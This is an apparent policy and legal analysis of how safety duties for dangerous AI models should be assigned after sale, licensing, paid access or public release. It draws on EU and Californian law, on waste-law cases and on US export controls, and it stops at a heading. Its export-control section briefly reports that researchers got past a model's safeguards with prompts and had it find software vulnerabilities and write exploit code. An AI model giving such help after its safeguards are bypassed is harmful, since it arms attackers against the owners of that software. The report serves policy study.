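# Who Is Responsible for a Dangerous AI Model After It Is Sold, Licensed or Handed On

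## What passes to the buyer, what duties exist, and three ways to assign them

A firm that trains a powerful AI model may then sell it, license it, offer paid access to it or release it to the public. Someone must still test the model, guard it against theft, report accidents involving it and withdraw it if it proves too dangerous. Existing and proposed laws differ on who that is. Some assign these duties based on what the model's holder intends, some based on who controls the model, and some based on who performed a particular act, such as training the model or putting it on the market.

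Who is responsible matters most for models that could do serious harm if misused. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Such safeguards need maintenance, but after a sale, the firm with the duty to maintain them may not have the means to do so.

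### What a model consists of

Modern general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and change it without help from the firm that trained it. Unlike a lorry, a model can be sold while the seller keeps a copy, and the buyer has no easy way to check whether this has happened.

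Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do. Most of it traditionally goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which the developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

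Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower material, such as a large collection of X-ray images. It usually takes far less compute than the original training. The firm that first trained the model is called the upstream developer, and a firm that trains someone else's model further is called a downstream modifier.

A customer can use and modify a model without holding its weights. Through an application programming interface, or API, the customer's software sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so customers can modify the model. Customers can also train a smaller model of their own on the answers, a technique called distillation, which passes on some of the original's abilities.

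In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer lets anyone download the weights. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, warns companies not to confuse this with open-source software. Open-weight licences often limit commercial use, redistribution or the training of competing models. Most such releases also leave out the training data and the software that produced the model.

### What the seller can still do

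A transfer gives another party a model or the use of it. It can be a sale of all rights, a licence of a copy, paid access, a public release, or a sale of the company that owns the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale, from fully closed through API access to downloadable and fully open. The scale measures how much an outsider receives, but what the developer gives up matters just as much for responsibility. A developer that sells every right and deletes its own copy gives up everything without opening the model to the public.

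*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of a developer that hosts its own model: it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke a customer's access and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. The table sorts the powers into four groups.

| Transfer | See how others use the model | Change or repair it | Cut off a user | Recall it |
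|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of all rights, no copy kept | No | No | No | No |
| Licence of a copy | Only through the licensee's reports or software built into the copy | Can offer an update, which the licensee must install | By ending the licence, if the licensee obeys or a software lock holds | Can demand deletion, but cannot easily verify it |
| Paid access | Yes | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes | Yes |
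| Public release of the weights | No | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to adopt | No | Can remove its own download page, but not the copies |
| Sale of the company | The company keeps the powers it had, under a new owner | Same | Same | Same |

A developer that sells paid access can still restrict the model, though this is harder in practice than the row for paid access suggests. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, describes restrictions on particular users or capabilities, which give a developer options between doing nothing and switching the model off. But restricting a model costs money, and the developer can expect complaints from shareholders and from customers who have come to depend on it.

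Licences that give the customer a copy of the model vary widely. *Structured access* (2022) describes copies that run on the customer's own hardware with built-in limits on use, protection against tampering, and a time-limited licence that the developer can revoke, though it says these measures are likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents. A licensee that receives the bare weights is under no technical restraint. The contract may forbid fine-tuning or resale, and the licensor can sue over a breach, but a breach doesn't stop the model from running.

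A developer gives up the most control when it releases a model publicly. It may ask users to sign terms before they download the model, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests, and a hosting site may take the model down, which stops many casual users. Neither step gives the developer control over a copy on a private disk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but nobody can close an open one.

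Some companies are a middle case because they run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. They can monitor their customers and cut them off, much as a developer with an API can, although they may have had no part in training the model. The firm that trained the model has no control over those customers.

### What buyers of AI companies actually acquire

When an AI company is sold, the buyer does not always get a model and everything that belongs to it. *Buying The Black Box* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, advises buyers to establish first what they are buying. It may be a model that the target company built and owns, an adapted version of a public model, a collection of data, or a "wrapper", meaning an application that runs on another firm's model. Buyers should also check whether the target owns its model's weights or only has a licence to them. The buyer of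 a wrapper gets no model, and the supplier of the underlying model can change its terms the day after closing.

The value may lie outside the weights. Katten's *AI deals call for tailored approach to address hidden risks* notes that in some transactions the key asset is the dataset. The law firm Skadden warns that a purchase can lose its value if key technical experts leave. Their departure also matters for safety, because they may be the only people who know what went into the model and which tests it failed.

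A company can control a model's distribution without owning the model. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B* (Daws, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face outright. Hugging Face runs a major download site where other developers publish their models, so the purchase includes the power to remove other firms' models from the site.

A month earlier, Nvidia had made a different kind of deal with Poolside, a startup that builds AI models. According to *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models, offers jobs to 109 of its staff and invests $1 billion in the remaining company. The three founders stay, and Poolside insists in its letter to investors that the deal is not an acquisition. Nvidia had used the same structure with two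 hardware firms, Groq and Enfabrica.

Google has made similar deals. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports a payment of $80 million to $90 million to license technology and hire more than 20 researchers. It also mentions Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf in 2025 and its non-exclusive licence to the chatbot company Character.AI's language-model technology in 2024.

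In deals like these, the seller continues to exist and keeps its technology, but much of the knowledge of how that technology works moves to the buyer. A rule that applied only when the company changed hands would not cover them. Merger law already has this problem. Reuters notes that such deals, unlike the purchase of a controlling stake, do not require review by US antitrust regulators, and that a senior Justice Department official has called efforts to sidestep scrutiny a "red flag". If safety duties depended on who owned the company, firms could presumably structure deals to avoid those duties too.

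### The duties, and what a firm needs to perform them

A regulatory duty is something a public authority can require of an actor even if no harm has occurred. The main duties for powerful models come from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models.

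Testing is the most obvious duty. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its failures. An outsider can do some of this through an API, but thorough testing requires more. Testers need the weights or fine-tuning access to find out what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and they need to know the training data to check whether it included the test questions. A buyer that received the weights without the records can still run tests, but it can't be sure what some of the results mean.

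California also requires disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that certain developers must publish a framework describing how they handle the risks of their models, post a report before making a new model available to third parties, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Meeting these duties mainly requires knowledge of how the model was trained. A buyer can describe how it will store and deploy the model, but it must rely on the seller's documents, if it received them, to report how the original developer judged the risks during training.

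Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights is almost the only party who can secure it. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) includes adequate cybersecurity among the European duties. A seller that kept no copy has nothing left to secure, while a licensor still has its own copy to secure and can do little to protect the licensee's. Each licensed copy also gives thieves another target, and they could use a stolen model much as anyone can use an open-weight one, including with its safeguards removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

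Both the European and the Californian rules require firms to report serious incidents, but a firm can't report an incident it never learns about. A developer that offers its model through an API has logs of how the model is used. Cooley points out that when a company runs its own copy of an open-weight model, that company takes over monitoring use, controlling access and fixing security holes. The developer may then first learn of an accident from news reports.

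The last duty is to correct or withdraw the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, even if no injured person has come forward. The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Repairing a model requires its weights and some knowledge of how it was trained, and repairing copies that others hold requires their cooperation. Recalling a model requires the power to cut off every user, which a provider has if it sells access. A provider that released the weights can't cut off people who have already downloaded them, but it can comply with the letter of the request by taking down its download page.

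The same gap exists at the other end of the chain. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that firms selling services to the public may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. A small company that uses a model through an API can see its own customers' complaints, but it cannot inspect the weights or retrain the model, and it may know almost nothing about the training data.

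Liability is separate from regulatory duties. It is the obligation to compensate someone who has been harmed, and it normally arises after the harm, when that person makes a claim. A firm may fail to file a safety report without injuring anyone, or owe damages even though it did everything its regulator asked. A seller can promise to reimburse the buyer for any damages, and dealmakers negotiate hard over such promises because a buyer who takes over a model trained on disputed data may also take over the lawsuits. Such a promise moves money between the two firms but does not by itself change which of them a regulator can order to run a test.

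### Intent, control and function

A legislator who wants to assign these duties after a transfer needs a test for picking out the right actor. Three kinds recur.

Under a holder-intent test, duties depend on what the holder intends to do with an item, or knows the next holder will do with it. A shop may sell a kitchen knife to a cook, but not to a customer who has just said he plans to stab someone. The test is attractive because the same item, including an AI model, can be harmless with one holder and dangerous with another. But intent is hard to prove, since intentions change and a buyer has every reason to describe its own as innocent.

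A control-based test puts the duties on whoever can decide what happens to the model, just as a driver must keep to the speed limit whoever owns the car. The result depends on what counts as control. Legal control is a right to decide, from ownership or a contract, while factual control is the ability to decide in practice. A licensor with a right to forbid some use of the model has legal control over that use, but a licensee with the weights on its own machines has factual control.

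Data protection law already has to deal with this split. European and British rules treat a "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, differently from a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. Brown notes that companies selling AI as a service may call themselves processors in their terms of service while acting as controllers, for instance by using customers' data to improve their own products. Under those rules, a firm's label in the contract does not settle which of the two it is. A law on AI models could define control by the contract or by what happens in practice, and it needs to specify which.

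A functional test assigns duties according to what an actor has done. The electrician who wired a house, for example, must certify the wiring even if the house has since changed owners. For models, the relevant functions are training, substantial modification and placing on the market. The AI Act defines a provider this way. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes a provider as a body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. Without a cut-off for modification, every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model would count as a provider, and EU guidelines use one third of the original training compute as a rough threshold.

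One advantage of assigning duties by function is that functions leave records. A training run produces invoices and logs, and a product launch has a date. But a firm that trained a model is still its trainer after selling it completely, so a purely functional rule may continue to hold the firm to duties that only the new holder can fulfill. A rule based on factual control avoids that problem but has the opposite one, because it places the testing duty on a buyer that has the weights and does not know how they were produced.

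### The example sale

A single invented transaction makes it easier to compare the answers that different rules give. Both firms and all the figures are fictitious.

Firm A has annual revenue above $500 million. It trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, at a cost of $250 million. It then deals with Firm B in one of three ways:

1. Firm A sells all rights in the model to Firm B and keeps no copy.
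2. Firm A licenses a copy of the weights to Firm B and keeps its own.
3. Firm A sells Firm B access only, and the weights stay on Firm A's computers.

In a variant of the licence, Firm B spends $50 million training its copy further with 4×10^25 operations, which is one fifth of Firm A's compute at the same price per operation. The resulting model took 2.4×10^26 operations to train in total, and Firm B performed a sixth of them, so it matters a good deal whether a law counts Firm B's own operations or the total.

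Suppose that some months later a customer of Firm B finds that the model gives detailed help with an attack on a power grid. If Firm B has only access, Firm A can look at the logs, repair the model and cut off the customer the same day. If Firm B has a licensed copy, Firm B must notice the problem and act on it, although the people who know how the model gained this ability probably still work at Firm A. After an outright sale, those people probably still work at Firm A, but Firm A no longer has the model to repair. In the variant, both firms may be unable to tell at first whether the ability came from the original training or from Firm B's.

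## Shell's pesticide and Shell's diesel: the intent test in waste law

Waste law has used a test of the holder's intent for decades. The European Union's *Directive 2008/98/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines waste as any substance or object that its holder "discards or intends or is required to discard". The holder is whoever produced the waste or possesses it. The definition does not depend on what the thing is made of or how dangerous it is. The EU also keeps a list of wastes, but an item on the list counts as waste only if it also meets the definition.

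A washing machine is therefore a product while its owner uses it and becomes waste once she decides to throw it out, even though the machine itself has not changed. If a workshop then repairs it, it can become a product again, provided that there is demand for it, it meets the product rules and its use does no overall harm to health or the environment.

Once something counts as waste, its holder must treat it or have a waste business do so. Passing it on for preliminary treatment does not, as a general rule, end the holder's responsibility for the rest of the treatment. Previous holders, as well as the current one, may have to pay the costs. Intent can therefore decide whether these duties arise at all, but once they do, they can remain with a holder after the transfer.

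### The pesticide that spilled on delivery

In the United States, intent matters for a narrower group. CERCLA, a 1980 statute, makes four kinds of party responsible for contaminated sites: current owners and operators, those who owned or operated the site at the time of disposal, transporters who chose the site, and anyone who "arranged for" the disposal of a hazardous substance. The government can make these parties repay its cleanup costs, which is a form of liability, or order them to clean up the site themselves, which is closer to a regulatory duty.

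The leading case on arrangers is the US Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals in Arvin, California, bought a pesticide called D-D from Shell. Shell first supplied it in 55-gallon drums, but in the mid-1960s it began requiring distributors to store D-D in bulk and had it delivered by tanker truck. D-D often spilled as workers moved it from the trucks to the storage tank, and the buckets they put under the hoses sometimes overflowed or fell over.

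Shell knew about the spills. From the late 1970s it gave distributors safety manuals and offered them discounts for improving their facilities, and it later required an engineer's inspection. Brown & Bryant still remained a sloppy operator. It was insolvent by 1989, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site.

The trial court held Shell liable as an arranger, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed. The appeals judges accepted that Shell had not hired anyone to dispose of waste, but they thought it enough that disposal was a foreseeable by-product of the sale, because the statute's definition of disposal includes "spilling" and "leaking", which people rarely do on purpose. Shell had arranged the delivery, partly dictated how the transfer worked, known that some leakage was likely, and given advice and supervision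 on safety.

The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. The majority reasoned that to arrange something ordinarily means to act for a specific purpose, so an arranger must take "intentional steps to dispose of a hazardous substance". Shell would therefore be an arranger only if it sold D-D intending some of it to end up on the ground. Shell's knowledge of the spills could be evidence of that intent but could not prove it alone, particularly when the spills were a side effect of selling an unused, useful product. Shell's efforts to reduce spills through manuals and discounts were evidence against that intent, even though they had not worked very well.

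Justice Ginsburg dissented because Shell, besides knowing about the spills, had switched from drums to bulk delivery to save money and had specified the equipment for the transfer. The majority had noted that the spills happened after the pesticide came under Brown & Bryant's stewardship. When that happened depended partly on a delivery term in the contract, and she objected that a shipper could rewrite such a term whenever it liked. Her argument is about control, and it applies to any rule that lets the parties choose in their contract when responsibility passes.

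The Ninth Circuit also counted Shell's safety advice and supervision towards liability, whereas the Supreme Court treated the safety programme as evidence that Shell did not want the spills. I think the Supreme Court's reading gives sellers the better incentive, because a seller that becomes responsible by helping its customers has a reason to help them less.

The two railway companies in the same case were liable regardless of intent because they owned a small plot that Brown & Bryant leased. They had to pay 9% of the costs. CERCLA thus applies an intent test to sellers and something close to a control-based test to owners.

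### Useful products and sham sales

American lawyers call Shell's winning argument the useful product defence. A firm that pays someone to take away spent chemicals is plainly an arranger, but a firm that sells a new and useful product is not if the buyer later dumps it without the seller's knowledge. For the many deals in between, courts examine what the seller intended, even if the contract calls the deal a sale.

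The defence is often strong. ELR's *Team Enterprises, LLC v. Western Investment Real Estate Trust* (2011) describes a dry cleaner that sued the manufacturer of its equipment and asked the Ninth Circuit to infer intent from a failure to warn. The dry cleaner had no evidence that the manufacturer had designed the equipment to dispose of waste, and it lost. The defence can also cover scrap. In a Wisconsin case described in Taft's *Wisconsin Federal Court Follows Ninth Circuit's Support of CERCLA Useful Product Defense*, a paper manufacturer had no use for its offcuts but sold them, and the court held that the payment distinguished the deal from disposal.

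But charging a price does not always protect a seller from liability. General Electric sold scrap Pyranol, an industrial fluid containing toxic chemicals called PCBs, to a paint maker named Fletcher. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, General Electric later forgave Fletcher's debt for the Pyranol but declined to remove the stockpile, and in 1987 regulators found hundreds of drums. The First Circuit upheld the company's liability in *United States v. Gen. Elec. Co* (2012), noting that General Electric knew Fletcher had drums he would not use and did nothing about them. Similarly, in *California Dep't of Toxic Substances Control v. Alco Pac., Inc* (2007), available on FindLaw, firms that sold lead-bearing material to a processing plant could not escape liability before trial, because the evidence could support a finding that they were arranging for disposal.

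The most important case for AI is probably Dico's sale of several contaminated buildings in Des Moines. The buildings had PCBs in their insulation, and in 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered Dico to remove some of the contamination, seal in the rest, and keep testing and reporting. In 2007 Dico sold the buildings through an affiliate, Titan Tire, for $117,000. The buyer tore them down and stored the remains in an open field, where the EPA found PCBs.

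Dico pointed out that the steel beams were reusable. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's finding that Dico and Titan had nevertheless used the sale to dispose of the PCBs. The judge had found that the sale spared Dico cleanup costs more than ten times what the buyer gave in return. The sellers had not obtained an appraisal, advertised the buildings or looked for another buyer, and they had not told the buyer about the contamination or the EPA's order. Dico and Titan owed about $5.5 million in cleanup and enforcement costs, and Dico owed the same amount again in punitive damages.

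### The diesel that Shell took back

In September 2006 Shell loaded diesel onto a ship for a customer in Belgium. The ship's tanks still held some methyl tertiary butyl ether, a fuel additive, and the two liquids mixed. The mixture ignited too easily to sell as diesel, and the customer's environmental permit did not allow it to store such a liquid. The customer returned the mixture for a refund, and Shell shipped it back to the Netherlands, intending to blend it with another product and sell it.

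Dutch prosecutors charged Shell with moving waste across a border without notifying the authorities. Gard, a marine insurer, reports that Dutch authorities had in some instances considered any fuel discarded if a buyer rejected it, which led to several criminal investigations. The Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the diesel was waste. The CJEU answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 12 December 2013* (2013), usually called *Shell Nederland*, which applied an earlier directive with the same core definition of waste.

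The judges reasoned that waste is regulated because someone who has no use for a thing will see it as a burden and may dump it. A court should therefore look for signs of that attitude and should not read "discard" narrowly. The judges then considered the two holders separately. The Belgian customer could neither use nor store the fuel, but returning it under the contract for a refund did not count as discarding it. The risk of dumping was also low, especially since the fuel was valuable.

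Shell could not have intended to discard the fuel before it learned of the mistake. Afterwards, it could have sold the mixture as it was for nearly the normal price. The judges treated this as evidence in Shell's favour but not as decisive, because a valuable thing can still be waste and the price was not proof of what Shell meant to do. Shell's plan to blend the fuel and resell it decided the matter. Even then, resale had to be certain, without any waste-recovery process first, and the Rotterdam court still had to check that the plan was real. According to EUWID's *ECJ rules that accidental contamination does not render a product "waste"* (2014), the ECJ's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended the opposite result.

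A later case made intention easier to check. Tronex, a Dutch trader, was exporting appliances that shops had sent back or no longer wanted. As the UK Human Rights Blog (2019) explains, the CJEU held that such a consignment was waste if it contained appliances that were untested or not properly protected for transport. Surplus goods in unopened packaging were normally not waste. The law firm CMS concludes that intent to discard is judged objectively, so the holder's own account does not settle it.

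European courts have not always required intention. In a case summarised by the United Nations Environment Programme, fuel leaked by accident from tanks under a Brussels petrol station, and the Court of Justice of the European Union classed the polluted soil as waste, though the current directive excludes soil that has not been dug up. In the case about Shell's pesticide, by contrast, the American court would not treat even expected spills as something the seller had arranged.

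### Would the test work for AI models?

These rules do not cover AI models, and the courts did not have AI in mind. The comparison that follows is this report's own analogy and was not proposed in any of the works above.

An intent-to-discard test would free nearly every seller of a model from liability, because a firm that trains and sells a model is selling a useful product. The firm may well know that some users will misuse the model, but under *Burlington Northern* that knowledge would not be enough to make it liable. Its usage policies and safety documents would count in its favour, as Shell's manuals did, even if customers ignored them.

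The CJEU's reasoning about value does not carry over well to AI models either, because a high price is weak evidence that a model will be handled safely. The owner of valuable diesel is unlikely to dump it. The buyer of a valuable model also has a commercial reason to guard it against theft, but much of the danger comes from people using the model rather than discarding it. For instance, an ability to find security holes in software makes a model worth more to both defenders and attackers.

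Replacing intent with the Ninth Circuit's foreseeability standard would make the test too broad. Several developers have said they could not rule out serious misuse of their new models, so misuse is foreseeable in almost any sale. Export law has a narrower version, based on what a seller knows about a particular recipient's end use.

A firm could still be liable under the intent test if it offloads a model it can no longer safely keep. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous help and that its safeguards fail, then sells it cheaply to a small company without sharing the safety test results. A court could ask, as in the case of Dico's buildings, what repair would have cost, whether the seller looked for other buyers, and what it disclosed.

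But a developer that merely wants to be rid of a model can delete it at almost no cost, an option Dico didn't have. A developer that sells instead is probably trying to recover some of what it spent on training, which looks much like ordinary business. Selling lets it avoid the cost of making the model safe enough to keep in use, but only if somebody could have made it pay that cost. Dico's motive was easier to see because the EPA had already given it an order that was expensive to carry out. An intent test for models would likewise work best as a guard against evasion of duties that some other rule had already assigned.

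Copying makes the intent test even harder to apply to AI models. If a developer sells a dangerous model but keeps using its own copy, that is good evidence that it never meant to discard anything. Returning a model also settles little, because the licensee may still have a copy, whereas Shell's customer had no diesel left after sending it back.

Proving intent also takes time. Dico sold its buildings in 2007. A trial judge ruled against it without a full trial in 2012, but the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Dico, Inc* (2015) set aside the ruling on arranger liability because the facts about intent were in dispute. The final decision on appeal came twelve years after the sale. Courts can still award cleanup costs that late, but a duty to test a model is of little use unless both firms know on the day of the sale which of them must do the testing.

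A legislator could borrow from the Tronex case and presume that a seller is offloading a model unless it has tested the model and handed over the results. That would be much easier to enforce. The seller's intent would then matter little, because its duties would depend on whether it had done those two things.

### The example sale under an intent-to-discard test

Suppose Firm A sells Firm B all rights to a model at a price that reflects what the model can earn, and the model is later used to help attack a power grid. Under the intent test, Firm A is not responsible, even if its own testing had shown signs of the problem, because knowledge alone is not enough. Firm B bought the model to use it, so it is not discarding anything either. No one would have a duty to test or repair the model. That result is tolerable in waste law because ordinary product and chemicals rules apply to things that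 are not waste, but a law on AI models that relied on the intent test alone would have no other rules to fall back on.

The answer may change if Firm A knew about the dangerous ability, would have had to spend $40 million to remove it, and sold the model for $4 million to the only buyer it approached, without disclosing the tests. Those facts resemble Dico's. A court could make Firm A pay, but any repair would still be up to Firm B.

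If Firm A licenses the model, it keeps using its own copy, so it would be hard to show that it wanted to get rid of the model. If it sells access, it has not handed over the model at all. In the variant, Firm B's $50 million of further training would also help Firm A's case, because a buyer that spends that much on a model clearly has a use for it.

If a court held both firms liable in the variant, it would have to decide whether to divide the costs. In *Burlington Northern* the trial judge multiplied the railways' share of the land, 19%, by their share of the time, 45%, and by two thirds for the chemicals involved. He rounded the result up to 6%, then raised it to 9% to allow for error. Firm B's share of the training compute, one sixth, would be a poor measure of its share of the harm, because a short training run can add a dangerous ability or strip out a safeguard. Under CERCLA the firms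 would have to prove that there was a reasonable way to divide the harm. If they failed, each would be liable for the whole amount.

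## Export controls on Anthropic's models: duties that depend on the recipient's use

Like waste law, US export law has a test based on intent, but the exporter must consider what the recipient will do with the item, rather than whether the current holder wants to get rid of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2026 the department applied them to two AI models, and the developer switched both off worldwide the same evening.

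### How the rules bind exporters and later holders

BIS lists some items by type under codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs), and the code and destination together usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Even if an item wouldn't otherwise require a licence, the exporter needs one if it knows that the item is going to a forbidden use or user, such as the military intelligence service of certain countries.

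"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids the facts. A red flag is a sign that a deal may not be what it seems, such as a buyer who won't say what the item is for. The exporter must resolve it before going ahead, so a seller can't protect itself by asking nothing. Knowledge is enough to make a seller responsible under an export rule of this kind, though it was not enough in the case about Shell's pesticide, where Shell knew about the spills.

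BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, a letter in April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's own filing to investors.

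The duties continue after the first sale. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes its end user or end use within the same foreign country. Either can require a licence, and whoever reexports or transfers the item must get it, even if they never dealt with the American exporter. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

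### The letter of 12 June and the shutdown

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before a release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model.

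Three days after the release, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement also covered release to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and had no end date.

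Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American users. The company said it did this because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

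Anthropic argued that the finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

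On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), explains that the exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. For several days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes more sense as a rule about recipients than as a rule about the model's danger, because the government knew who the Mythos users were.

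Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. His announcement, quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. DW reports that he acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

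In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations, although a licence requirement no longer imposed that limit. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to expand access. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for testing. These promises resemble the testing and reporting duties in the European and Californian laws, but they came from a negotiation with one company, which announced them in a blog post.

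On the same day as the second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI accepted government approval rights over certain customers. MeriTalk describes a Congressional Research Service report of 31 July that set out options for Congress and covered the government's disputes with Anthropic, including a separate one with the Pentagon.

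### Is access an export?

The June letter was based on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second provision names particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, so a Canadian office worker needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The emerging-technology provision names no countries, so it may better support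 the letter's scope.

A more basic objection is that using a model through an API may not be an export, because the weights never leave the developer's computers. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

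Commerce could answer that access gives away part of the model, because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation, training its own model on huge numbers of answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to something like the programmer's source code. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access a release either.

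The comparison is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be a cheaper and more common way of copying what matters. Even so, the risk of distillation would support a control on bulk querying better than a ban on every foreign user. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Rozenshtein has also suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop some other controlled item. The letter instead put the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any item that they would help someone make.

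If the objection is right, export law can require a licence for sending weights abroad but not for providing paid access. This gap is odd because, for safety, the power to order a recall is most useful with paid access, where the developer can carry out the order.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion relied on a contractual right to use the model and argued that the directive went beyond the export statute. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, directly raised the question about access. A week after the complaint, the government withdrew the directive but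 kept the legal theory that would let it issue another.

### The control on model weights

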